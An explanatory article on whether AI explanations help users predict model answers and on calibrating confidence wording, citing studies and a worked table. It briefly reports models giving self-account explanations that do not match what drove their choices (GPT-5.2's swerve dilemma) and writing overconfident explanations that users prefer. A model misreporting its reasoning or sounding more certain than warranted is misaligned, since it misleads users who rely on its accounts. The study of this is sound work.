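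Predicting a model's answers is more useful when a user can check a few cases and apply what she learns to others. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain code containing a function whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". The function call could return numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. A programmer who knew this could watch for errors in other programs where the names don't match what the code does.

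But this explanation came from another AI system that tested edited versions of the prompt, not from Gemma. A user who wants a similar rule usually has only the chatbot's own account, which may be wrong. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car will kill four men unless it swerves and kills four women. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. For newer models, about 6% to 9% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

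Someone who sees both the BLT and pork belly answers might notice that they can't both follow from the same rule about pork, and would then know to check at least one of them. But someone who asked only about the BLT would see a sensible explanation and have no reason to doubt it.

Predicting what a model will say also matters when there is no agreed right answer. A company that uses a model to sort job applications may want to know whether the model would treat two similar applicants alike, and an explanation that helps the company predict the model's decisions is valuable for this.

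### Wording that matches the model's confidence

People in the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues lowered their estimates when an answer began with "I am not sure". This suggests having a model use those words only when its own confidence is low.

The researchers used existing data to simulate explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept only the ratings of "not sure" explanations where the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" where it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" where it was higher. In the remaining ratings, people's calibration error was 0.15, compared with 0.26 for ordinary explanations, and their AUC was 0.69 instead of 0.59. The AUC also rose for PaLM 2 (from 0.60 to 0.65) and GPT-4o mini (from 0.59 to 0.69), and the calibration error fell for both.

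These figures are somewhat optimistic because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings they then reported. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, both still better than with ordinary explanations. Also, no participant saw only matched wording. Someone who did might learn over time that "not sure" was a useful warning, or might stop noticing it.

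The study used prompts to change the models' wording and then selected from the results. It didn't train any models, although UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, announced that models "can be trained to provide explanations that enable users to gauge uncertainty".

The matched wording also didn't improve participants' own answers to the exam questions. They were better able to tell when the model was likely to be wrong, but didn't know enough to find the right answer. Matched wording might help people more at home, where they could look up the answer.

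Accepting just a model's confidently worded answers works only as well as its confidence predicts correctness. Suppose a model gets 63 of 70 easy questions and 12 of 30 hard ones right, and its user follows this rule.

| When the model says "I am sure" | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the easy questions only | 70 | 7 | 90% |
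| On the easy questions and half the hard ones | 85 | 16 | 81% |
| On every question | 100 | 25 | 75% |

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) finds that recent models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Changing the confidence cut-offs helps if a model is too confident by the same amount everywhere. It doesn't help if the model reports 80% confidence both for easy questions it gets right 95% of the time and for hard ones it gets right 60% of the time, because no cut-off can separate the two groups.

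Some of this overconfidence depends on how people ask for the model's confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 varied less with question difficulty than people's does. When the researchers asked for confidence before the answer, in separate prompts, the models were less overconfident and more sensitive to difficulty.

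The way an interface shows uncertainty also affects how people use an AI's answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which participants who saw the uncertainty of individual tokens (words or parts of words) agreed with the AI more often but were no better at detecting its errors. Participants who saw either a single rating for the whole answer or the uncertainty of relations within it were less confident in their own final answers. Those who saw the uncertainty of relations also clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, and they may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

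Numerical ratings also suit ordinary conversation poorly, since few people ask a chatbot to state its confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) therefore argues for hedged language and tests it against a large collection of human judgements about what hedging phrases mean.

Developers may have little incentive to add hedges. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that users prefer answers that sound certain, and that training on their preferences may make models sound more certain. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the same training could explain why models with fairly well-calibrated probabilities write overconfident explanations. They also propose that a model that has committed to an answer may continue with text that supports it, much as people tend to defend choices they have made. They didn't test either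 explanation.
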